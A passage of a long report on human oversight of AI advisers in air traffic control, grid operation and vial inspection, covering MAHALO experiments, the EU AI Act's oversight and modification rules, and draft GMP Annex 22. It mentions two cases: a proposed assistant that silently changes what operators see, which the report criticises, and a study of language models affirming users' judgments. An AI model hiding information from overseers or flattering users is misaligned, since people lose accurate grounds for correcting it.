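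Controllers may also have rejected advice because they were biased against machines. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. In questionnaires, the controllers rated the human source more favorably, but only four of them provided complete data. The researchers also gave the trainees a more informative display. The trainees thought it made the advice easier to understand, but it had little effect on what they did. The study is too small to settle the question, but inconsistency alone could explain many of the rejections.

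If an expert solves the same problem differently on different days, any system trained on that expert's choices learns partly from random variation.

### MAHALO: personal advice and explained advice

The European project MAHALO replaced the replays with machine learning and tested whether explanations help. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyzes data from 32 of them. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they handled two of those conflicts again, nine times each, with an AI adviser.

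The nine versions combined three kinds of advice with three displays. Personal advice followed the controller's preferences, group advice followed those of the participants as a group, and optimized advice was chosen to keep aircraft apart with little detour, regardless of either set of preferences. The simplest display showed only the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict, and the third also explained the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

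Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and work with the other aircraft.

The kind of advice mattered, but not in a consistent way:

| Conflict | Separation that the optimized advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
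| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimized |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimized, ahead of group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, ahead of optimized |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalization makes advice more acceptable, but controllers agreed significantly more with personal than with optimized advice in only one of the four conflicts, and in another they preferred the optimized advice. Weak personal models may be one reason. Six solutions per type of conflict were too few to train them, so the researchers built each model from patterns in the controller's past choices. But most controllers had varied which aircraft they chose, which way they turned it and how much distance they left.

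The researchers think that separation distance explains much of the rest. They divided the controllers by whether their usual distance was close to the optimized advice or further from it. In Italian conflict B with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer group kept the advised distance, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. But each group had only seven or nine people. Seven measures, four conflicts and three displays make 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would appear significant by chance. The researchers found 11 significant differences, so the pattern is probably real, but any single difference could be due to chance.

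Explanations had no significant overall effect, though there were hints that they made controllers less willing to accept advice. They can still be useful, because a display that shows the intended distance lets a controller see at once if they want a different one. Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, which will sometimes mean rejecting it. The experiment does not show whether the controllers' changes were improvements.

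### Advice that adds something

If an assistant proposes exactly what the controller would have done, accepting the advice saves time but does not improve the decision. Only different advice can contain something the controller would have missed, and controllers in the MUFASA experiment accepted such advice less often. A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor design goal, since the easiest way to achieve it is to copy the experts, including their mistakes.

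Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw 20 guidelines from MAHALO and advise against making imitation the main aim. They want systems to look for the best solution, take personal preferences into account where appropriate, and explain any advice that goes against them. For instance, if two turns are equally safe and use the same amount of fuel, the assistant could propose the one the controller usually chooses. If an unfamiliar turn saves four minutes of flying, the assistant could propose it and show the time saved.

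They also conclude that explanations are unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing. This is less convincing, because a controller has to check advice to know whether it is right. A familiar turn can still be wrong, for example if it leads toward a storm the software does not account for.

Experts disagree about when the advice should appear. Cocchioni and colleagues want it to appear before the controller decides what to do. Herrmann suggests that companies encourage employees to make up their own minds first. Early advice avoids conflicting with a plan the person has already made, but it may also keep the person from thinking of alternatives. The experiments with physicians and loan applications suggest that deciding first is not reliable protection either.

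Cocchioni and colleagues argue that air traffic controllers who bear final responsibility for safety need the power to change or reject AI advice. The controllers in MAHALO generally appreciated having that power. The researchers believe this flexibility is worth the slight loss when a controller makes an optimal solution worse, but they did not measure the tradeoff.

### How an assistant proposes switching actions

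Grid operators can compare several options side by side instead of choosing between familiar and unfamiliar advice. Their main problem is congestion, when more electricity flows through a line than it can safely carry. They can pay power plants to change their output or reroute the electricity by switching. In a substation, lines meet at metal conductors called busbars. Opening the switch between two busbars splits the substation electrically, so electricity takes other paths through the grid. Switching costs almost nothing, whereas congestion management in Germany cost 2.9 billion euros in 2024.

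The difficulty is the number of combinations. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, describe software that searches them in three steps:

1. It lists the switching actions that are physically possible and would not cut off part of the grid.
2. It makes random changes to combinations of these actions and tests tens of thousands of combinations per second with a simplified model of the grid. It keeps a varied set of good ones.
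3. It checks the most promising with a full model and shows the results to the operator.

The software tests each combination against the failure of individual lines and other equipment, because operators must keep the grid within its limits even if something breaks. Its main measure of congestion is

total overload = Σ max(worst flow − limit, 0)

where the worst flow is the highest flow on a line after any of these failures, and Σ means adding up over all lines. Suppose one line can carry 1,000 megawatts but would have to carry 1,120 after a failure, and another can carry 800 and would carry 780. The total overload is 120, because spare capacity on the second line does not offset the overload on the first.

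One option might reduce this to 30 by splitting a single substation, and another might reduce it to zero by splitting three. The second looks better by this measure but moves the grid further from the fully connected state that operators understand best. Westerbeck and colleagues show operators the range of tradeoffs and let them choose, rather than trying to quantify that risk.

The software was also designed to leave people time to review its options. Planners in Germany spend about 45 minutes finding switching solutions by hand, and planners in Belgium aim for less than 30, so the software has to finish within 15 minutes. That leaves about 30 minutes for review in Germany and at most 15 in Belgium. At three minutes per option, that is enough for about ten options in Germany and at most five in Belgium. In that time, operators may also have to study short circuits and dynamic stability,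 which the software does not check.

Faster search gives operators more time to review a proposed action but does not shorten the review itself. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents an assistant that proposed switching actions on a benchmark grid in under a second, with the final choice left to the operator. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats producing advice that operators can audit as a separate challenge from performing well on simulated grids.

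#### GridOptions in the control room

The Dutch-German grid operator TenneT already uses GridOptions, a tool that searches for ways to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead and gives control room operators evidence for and against several options. The operators make every decision and arrange the switching, partly by telephone. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission grid operator.

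*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four operators completed all of them without help. Trust in the tool averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators then rated it very easy to use, but the researchers had chosen two of them because they did so well on the tasks.

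Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test never included poor advice. The test shows that operators can find and compare the options, but not that they would notice if every option on the screen were bad. The researchers suggest testing this next.

### An assistant that learns from the operator

In most of these systems, information flows mainly from the software to the operator. Mussi and colleagues propose an assistant that also learns from operators. Their prototype's four panels show the state of the grid, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. In one example, the assistant reports an overloaded line and recommends either switching at a substation or reducing a generator's output by 3 megawatts. The operator chooses, and the assistant learns from the choice and any feedback. Operators may know about a storm, a protest or an accident that the assistant has no data on.

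Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier design in which the assistant warns operators when it has little confidence in its own actions, early enough for them to prepare a manual solution. They also propose *mirroring*, in which the assistant shows operators patterns in their own decisions. For example, it could point out that an operator handled the same congestion differently last week. This feedback might have interested the controllers who rejected their own solutions.

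An assistant that learns mainly from the suggestions operators accept will tend to offer more of what they already do, and it could gradually stop proposing the unfamiliar options that make it useful. To avoid this, engineers could record the operator's choice, the reason for it and the later result separately, and have the assistant always offer at least one option that differs from the operator's habits.

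More worryingly, Mussi and colleagues also suggest that the assistant could estimate an operator's stress from physiological data and adapt the information it shows without the operator being explicitly aware of this. Operators cannot ask for missing information if they do not know the software has left it out. A safer version would announce each change and let the operator switch it off.

The article makes different proposals for each industry:

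| Industry | Proposed role of the AI | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Recommend ways to relieve congestion in real time | Choose an action and give feedback |
| Railways | Reschedule trains, either jointly with people or automatically | Compare alternatives, or supervise and set priorities |
| Air traffic | Propose how to divide airspace among controllers | Approve each plan, or revise it afterward at the highest level of automation |

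At the highest levels of automation, people would no longer decide each case. Mussi and colleagues suggest making the person a "director" who instructs one or more AI agents, because passive supervisors lose attention and skill. The idea is plausible, but a director who sets priorities in the morning has less control over an individual train than a dispatcher who approves each change.

These are mostly untested designs. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that AI4REALNET, the European project behind them, had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios by September 2025, but it gives no results from trials with operators. In February 2026, AI4REALNET (2026) presented AINETUS, a platform that connects the operator's screen with a grid simulator and AI agents. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the energy software foundation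 LF Energy will host the platform.

Other tools from 2026 are closer to everyday work but more limited. Planners at two European grid operators are evaluating the switching software by Westerbeck and colleagues, who have not yet reported how often planners follow it. VDE (2026), the German electrical engineering association, describes GridCompanion, an assistant from the research organization Fraunhofer that helps control room staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid.

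### Official guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team. Viebahn and colleagues place GridOptions in the first group, because people make every decision and carry it out. EASA's 2024 concept paper divides teaming into *cooperation* and *collaboration*. In cooperation, the AI carries out tasks toward the person's goal, and the person keeps full authority. In collaboration, the person and the AI share a goal and an understanding of the situation and can negotiate a solution, and the person has only partial authority. The pulp mill operator who expected to agree with the AI on what to do was describing something close to collaboration.

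In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, which covers assistance and teaming, and opened it for consultation until February 2026. The proposal sets out general specifications, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. A consultation draft is not binding, so an air traffic control provider can use it to prepare but cannot cite it as approval for a system.

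For power plants, factories and grids, the closest equivalent is a set of voluntary joint principles that cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Germany and other countries published in December 2025. The principles cover the use of AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. They advise companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions, test AI before connecting it to live equipment, and make sure the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. They also recommend sending data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection into the control system, which leaves the operator to carry out any change.

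The agencies are particularly wary of language models, which they say should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such plants. An operator could still ask one to find a procedure or summarize an alarm log, as long as the equipment that trips a pump or disconnects a line works without the model.

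## The EU AI Act: what human oversight requires of makers and users

The cybersecurity agencies' principles are voluntary. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and the duty does not apply to industry yet. It was to begin in August 2026, but standards and national authorities were behind schedule, so lawmakers postponed it in the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026.

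The Act calls the maker of a system its *provider* and the company that uses it the *deployer*. Under Article 3, a provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A grid company that builds a protection system for its own use is therefore both provider and deployer.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk

An industrial AI system can be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a pressure vessel or equipment for explosive atmospheres, if EU law requires a third party to assess that product. It can also be high-risk as a safety component used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Mines and pulp mills are not on that list, so AI that advises on their processes is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product.

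A mill could still come under the Act if it uses AI to evaluate its staff. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), which summarizes draft European Commission guidelines, lists performance evaluations among the high-risk uses. That would include AI that rates operators by their overrides.

Since the Omnibus, a *safety component* is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimization, user assistance or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Three examples show how this works:

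| What the AI does | Is it high-risk? | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects a grid transformer before a fault can start a fire | Yes, as a safety component in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Stops a robot when a person enters its cell | Yes, if machinery law requires a third-party assessment | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| Recommends reagent doses for copper flotation | Probably not | Not applicable |

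The transformer is the clearest case. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines cover systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure and exclude those that only inform or optimize. GridOptions, which shows operators ways to prevent congestion, would probably be excluded. LEAG's anomaly dashboard is harder to classify. It only informs operators, but the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* treats detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if missing it could hurt someone. That page is about products, not power supply, so the dashboard's classification may depend on how the provider describes its purpose.

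The robot example also comes from the Commission's page. Another example there is an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. The Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's direct scope but kept pressure equipment in it. A system that shuts down a pulp digester to prevent an explosion would therefore have to meet the Act's oversight requirements directly, while one that recommends a cooking temperature probably would not.

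A bad flotation recommendation usually causes only a loss of copper. But some plants use sodium hydrosulfide, which releases toxic gas if the slurry becomes too acidic. If a wrong dose could expose workers to the gas, the exclusion for optimization would no longer apply. Even then, the recommender would be high-risk only if it were also part of a product that needs a third-party assessment.

Leaving the decision to an operator does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the reason given in the draft guidelines is that human involvement does not change what a system is for. The Act exempts some systems on the infrastructure list that only prepare for a human assessment, but Cuatrecasas reports that this exemption does not cover systems that make a specific recommendation.

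#### Systems already in use

The requirements apply to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. If a system is already in use by then, its provider and deployer are exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exemption gives companies a reason not to update older models. A grid company that retrains a 2026 model in 2028, using its operators' corrections, could lose the exemption if the change is significant. Leaving the model unchanged would be legally simpler, even if it keeps making an error that operators have reported.

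### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

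The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions. For the transformer, operators would need to know which kinds of fault the AI cannot detect and whether its sensors are working. A manual alone is unlikely to be enough. In the heart-sound experiment, most physicians did not notice that the AI had become unreliable.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five clauses, because people can know about the bias and still accept wrong advice. Article 14 does not require the provider to show that overseers catch errors.

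The third clause covers interpreting the output correctly. If a screen shows a fault score of 0.8, an operator has to know whether that is a probability or a distance from normal readings. The clause mentions interpretation tools but does not require a particular kind of explanation, so a provider can choose feature importance, counterfactuals or something simpler.

The fourth clause comes closest to giving the overseer final authority. In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The clause sets no minimum time for the overseer to act. When the AI disconnects a transformer in a fraction of a second, the operator can only reconnect it afterward. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also allows limits on the overseer's power, which matters for protective systems. Letting an operator cancel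 a robot's safety stop while someone is in the cell would defeat the purpose of the stop.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, for example with a stop button. This is easy for software that only gives advice, but switching off the AI in a protective system is safe only if other protection takes over or the equipment stops too.

These clauses protect an operator's ability to override a particular output, but they do not give operators a right to a feedback interface or a say in how the model is modified. Article 14 requires human approval of each output only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An industrial system may act first and let the operator override it, or act entirely by itself, if the oversight suits the risk.

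### Instructions, accuracy and logs

Overseers depend on information from the provider. Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable situations in which it could become dangerous, the oversight measures, and any changes the provider has planned.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not set a figure. It also requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen when a system learns from recommendations that operators accepted without checking.

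Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system is working. For the biometric systems, the log must also identify the people who verified a result. The Act sets no such requirement for industrial systems, so a log might meet the wording of Article 12 without showing who overrode an output or why.

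### What the company using the system must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An operator who needs a manager's permission to reject each output would arguably lack the necessary authority.

The company must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses the system in the workplace. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

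The company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months may be too short in a plant. If an operator dismisses a bearing alarm in January and the bearing fails in September, engineers will want the January record.

The Omnibus weakened a separate duty to train staff in AI. Companies must now take measures to help their employees understand AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The Omnibus did not change Article 26, so people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

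The Act lets companies decide how to staff oversight. It sets no minimum number of overseers, no maximum number of recommendations per hour and no minimum time for reviewing each one. A company that gave one operator 30 recommendations an hour, each needing three minutes to review, would not exceed any stated limit, but it would struggle to argue that the operator had the necessary support. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, finds that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is less clear about the particular duties of the companies involved.

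### When a correction changes who is responsible

An override does not change the system that the provider assessed. If a correction changes the model, the system may no longer match that assessment, which can trigger a new assessment or make the deployer legally responsible as the provider.

This depends on whether the change is a *substantial modification*. Under Article 3, a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Unplanned retraining is therefore not automatically a substantial modification, but the Act does not specify how much performance must change before compliance is "affected". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, covers substantial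 modification and its consequences for the companies involved.

Whether an older system keeps its exemption depends on the same question, because the Act's recitals treat a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification (European Union, 2024).

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a system's provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of an ordinary one in a way that makes it high-risk. A power company could become a provider almost by accident if it connected an advisory dashboard to an automatic shutdown that protects workers, because the dashboard would then be a safety component.

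The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but must cooperate with the new one. The Omnibus spells out what this cooperation can include, such as technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The duty to cooperate does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors of advisory software therefore have good reason to put this restriction in their contracts. A plant that ignored it would take on the provider's duties without a right to the vendor's help under this provision.

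#### Changes planned in advance

A system can keep learning in use without repeating the assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation, because the Act does not treat such changes as substantial modifications. The recitals describe this learning as automatic adaptation, so it is uncertain whether the provision covers engineers who retrain a model once a month. But the definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes in any case.

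A provider cannot know in advance what operators will report, so it can only describe which corrections the system will accept, how engineers will retrain the model, what tests the new version must pass and how far its performance may change. The Act requires a detailed description but does not settle whether such a plan is specific enough.

#### A worked example

Suppose a grid company uses AI to detect internal faults in transformers and disconnect the faulty ones. The provider tested the AI on 200 recorded faults. It detected 196, so the provider lists a detection rate of 98 percent in the instructions. In the past year, the AI also disconnected healthy transformers 12 times, and operators marked each disconnection as a mistake.

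Engineers retrain the model on these corrections. On last year's data, the new version makes only three false disconnections, but it catches 188 of the 200 recorded faults, or 94 percent. Operators would probably welcome this version, because they would see fewer false disconnections and would rarely find out about a missed fault. The legal result depends on what the provider planned and who makes the change:

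| What happens | Is it a substantial modification? | Who is the provider afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's plan requires at least 194 detected faults, and the company rejects the new version | No, because the system does not change | The original provider |
| Engineers improve the new version until it catches 195, and the company installs it under the plan | No, if the plan is specific enough | The original provider |
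| There is no plan, and the company retrains the model itself and installs the version that catches 188 | Very probably, because the system no longer meets its stated accuracy | The grid company |
| There is no plan, and the original provider retrains the model and installs that version | Very probably | The original provider, which must repeat the assessment |

In the third case, the grid company would need its own quality management system, technical documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring plan. For infrastructure systems, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. Documenting the model would be harder, because the company may never have seen the original training data.

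If an unplanned version still caught 196 faults and made fewer false disconnections, the company could argue that the change did not affect compliance. It would have to check the training data as well as accuracy, because the Act sets quality requirements for those data and they would now include the operators' labels.

A filter like the one ABB built for LEAG would be harder to fit into such a plan because each mark can change the system's behavior immediately. In a high-risk system, the provider could have the software replay recorded faults after each mark and reject any mark that would hide one of them.

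### Machines that change their own behavior

The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, has its own rules for "self-evolving behaviour". It requires a third-party assessment for safety components that use machine learning and behave in this way. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is expected to evolve. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The system must also allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year.

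The Regulation does not define self-evolving behavior. A robot's camera system that adapts by itself during use would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a model would qualify if it changes only when engineers retrain it on operators' corrections, or if it never changes after delivery. The answer can also determine whether a third-party assessment is required, and therefore whether the AI is high-risk.

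Under the Omnibus, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on oversight, logs, instructions and accuracy, among others. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The list of articles they must reflect does not include Article 26, so a factory that uses an AI-protected machine may have no duty under these rules to appoint a competent overseer with authority. General workplace safety law still applies.

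### Standards and guidance

Providers do not yet have an official technical standard for human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

A provider can comply without following a harmonized standard, but if it follows one whose reference is in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard for oversight, the provider has to show for itself that its oversight measures are adequate. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can also use those written for the AI Act.

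Official guidance is mostly unfinished too. The European Commission published its draft on high-risk classification in May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) note that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

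The classification draft leaves the details of oversight to other guidelines. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, on substantial modification, and on who becomes the provider. The Omnibus added Article 26 to this list. These guidelines will matter more than the classification draft for plants that want to use expert feedback.

### Can one overseer carry the duty?

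Critics argue that the Act expects too much of the person overseeing the system. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one specialist points out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result. Ben Green proposes that organizations first show that their planned oversight works. This would address the problem, but Article 14 does not require it.

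Overseers may also be penalized for using their authority. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) argues that the Act requires someone who can override the system, but that AI systems penalize that person. In chatbots, for example, the model determines how much correction from a user counts as normal, and the user may have to start over. This is an opinion piece, and the example has little bearing on a protective system, which does not respond to criticism. But an employer could also penalize overrides, because the cost of an unnecessary shutdown is visible to everyone in a plant, unlike the accident that a necessary shutdown prevented. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority, but it does not expressly stop a company from disciplining an operator for an override made in good faith.

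Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, makes the more basic criticism that the Act treats oversight mainly as a relationship between an AI system and the person assigned to oversee it. On Banks's *relational* account, professionals develop and maintain their expertise by working with others, so good oversight depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. An AI system can weaken these relationships if its output seems so certain that people stop asking each other for advice.

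In a control room, oversight would then include the shift handover, a second opinion from a colleague and regular contact with the model's engineers. Feedback would also matter more than it does in Article 14. Banks cites research in which professionals work with technologists to curate data and monitor models, much as the EXPLAIN project intended.

Banks's examples come mainly from courts, hospitals and news organizations. In one study Banks cites, language models affirmed their users' judgments 49 percent more often than people did. That is relevant to a maintenance chatbot, but less so to a Kappa forecast, which does not take the operator's opinion as input.

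Defenders of the Act can reply that it allows relational oversight without requiring it. Article 26 refers to people in the plural, requires support for them and lets companies organize the work as they choose. Article 14 also gives oversight a limited role, especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so the overseer is not meant to make up for a badly designed system.

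Naming individuals is also practical, because an inspector can check whether an operator had training and authority much more easily than whether colleagues talk to each other enough. A company could name one person on each shift who can stop the system, and also give that person a colleague to consult and an engineer to call.

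## Drug manufacturing: expert feedback in a process that must stay validated

Drug manufacturers in the EU already have to name an individual who answers for the product. *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?*, an article from the industry training organization ECA Academy, explains that every company authorized to make medicines needs at least one *Qualified Person*. EU law defines this person's required education, experience and duties, and a batch cannot go on sale until they have certified it.

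In a consultation text, the European Commission (2016) divides batch release into three steps. Someone checks how the company made and tested the batch. The Qualified Person then certifies that the batch complies with good manufacturing practice and the product's marketing authorization, and finally the company gives it released status. An older version of the rules, the European Commission's *Annex to the Guide to Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products*, was meant partly to make the person who certified a batch easy to identify if the company had to investigate a defect or recall the batch.

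*Good manufacturing practice* (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines to the same standard every time. Manufacturers must validate each critical step of the process with documented tests, because testing the finished product is not enough. Many tests destroy the product, so manufacturers can test only a sample. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, a sample of 20 has only about a 2 percent chance of including a contaminated one. Cleanroom Technology's *EudraLex Volume 4 the 11 requirements of GMP* lists validation of critical steps among the basic requirements of the EU's GMP guide. Equipment and software that carry out these steps need similar evidence.

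A Qualified Person who certifies 20,000 vials relies on this evidence without having looked at the vials. According to ECA Academy's *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, the Qualified Person can delegate many checks and rely on the company's quality systems, but needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

GMP requires change control because the evidence applies only to the system that the company tested. Annex 11 of the GMP guide, on computerised systems, allows changes to a system, including its configuration, only under a defined procedure (quoted in ECA Academy's *Change Control for Computerised Systems*). Raising a camera's threshold for rejecting vials from 0.5 to 0.6 is therefore a controlled change, even without retraining. Under the AI Act, by contrast, only a substantial modification triggers the heaviest consequences.

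### Annex 22 is still a draft

The EU's GMP guide has no rules specific to AI yet. *General Regulatory Update* (Neary, 2026), a presentation by a manager at Ireland's medicines regulator, explains that European inspectors were revising Annex 11 when they decided to write a separate annex for AI. They drafted this new Annex 22 with PIC/S, an international organization of medicines inspectorates, so that factories outside the EU could follow the same text. The draft came out in July 2025, and the consultation closed that October.

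In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording could still change. Manufacturers can use the July 2025 text to prepare, but until the annex is final, Annex 11 and the general rules apply.

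Annex 11 is also being revised. The version in the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* extends risk management to every stage of a system's life and tightens the rules on suppliers, audit trails, electronic signatures and security. The audit trail rules matter for tracing experts' corrections, because an audit trail automatically logs who changed what and when. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported in spring that the drafting group had sorted around 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but still had to review them in detail. The validation annex will take longer. Its final revision is now due in April 2028, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026), so manufacturers may have to apply new AI rules alongside an old validation annex.

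### Which models the draft allows

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers machine learning in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are both static and deterministic. A static model does not change during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input.

Models that keep learning during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should generative AI or large language models. For less critical work, such as drafting training material, a company may use generative AI if qualified staff are responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

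This would rule out a filter like LEAG's for critical work, because each mark from an operator changes what the filter hides. Having an expert edit a rule by hand is different because nothing learns automatically, but the company would have to assess the edit before using it.

A deterministic model can still be wrong, but it makes the same mistake every time it is given the same image, so one test can find the mistake and a second can confirm it. The draft excludes language models by name, but repeatability is a weaker reason for excluding all of them, because engineers can configure some to give repeatable answers.

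### Preparing an AI system to inspect vials

Suppose a company fills 20,000 glass vials of an injectable drug per batch, and an AI model accepts or rejects each vial from a photograph. The company and its numbers are invented, but the procedure follows the draft.

The company first describes the model's intended use, including all common and rare variations in the vials and images. A process expert is responsible for making sure this description is adequate. A process expert is also responsible for the acceptance criteria, which are the results the model must achieve. The company must approve these criteria before acceptance testing begins, and cannot set them lower than the results its existing process already achieves. The company therefore has to measure how well its human inspectors do, which many companies may never have done. Here, the inspectors find 90 percent of each type of defect.

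The test vials must cover every type of defect, and several experts may need to check the labels independently. The company must keep these vials out of training, log access to the test data, and record how often it uses the data. During testing, the software records which features of an image led to each decision, for example as a heatmap. Someone then checks whether those features are relevant before the company approves the results. The draft calls for explanations only at this stage and does not require the company to show them to inspectors on the line, although similar heatmaps helped the Siemens workers catch the AI's errors.

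The software should also log a confidence score for each result in testing. If the score is very low, the company should consider having the model label the vial "undecided" instead of guessing, so that an inspector can decide.

#### Less testing in exchange for more review

A company may test the model less if a person makes the decision with the model's help, but it then has to control that person's role too. The description of the intended use has to include the operator's responsibility. The company has to monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. In critical work, it may need someone to review every output.

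Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online column, considers this the harder part because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. The experiments with physicians and loan applications support his concern. The draft is stricter on this point than Article 14 of the AI Act.

Reviewing every vial would also defeat the purpose of the system. One inspector would need about 56 hours to review 20,000 vials at ten seconds each. The company therefore tests the model fully and has inspectors examine only the rejected and undecided vials.

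### From one false reject to a new version

The model rejects a vial. An inspector holds it against a dark background, sees a bright speck rise to the surface and vanish, and concludes that it was an air bubble. The company's approved procedure lets trained inspectors return such vials to the batch, so the inspector overrides the rejection without changing the model.

The record should include the image and the inspector's name, as well as the model version, the decision and the reason. The draft requires records of human review only where the company has reduced its testing, and does not list what they should contain. Accepting a vial that the model rejected is riskier than rejecting one it accepted, because the accepted vial may reach a patient. The company could let any inspector reject a vial alone but require a second person to confirm a decision to accept one that the model rejected.

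#### Looking for a pattern

By the end of the batch, the model has rejected 500 vials and inspectors have returned 400 of them. After six batches they have returned 2,400, and an engineer finds that bubbles account for 2,000 of these, a pattern that no single override would have revealed.

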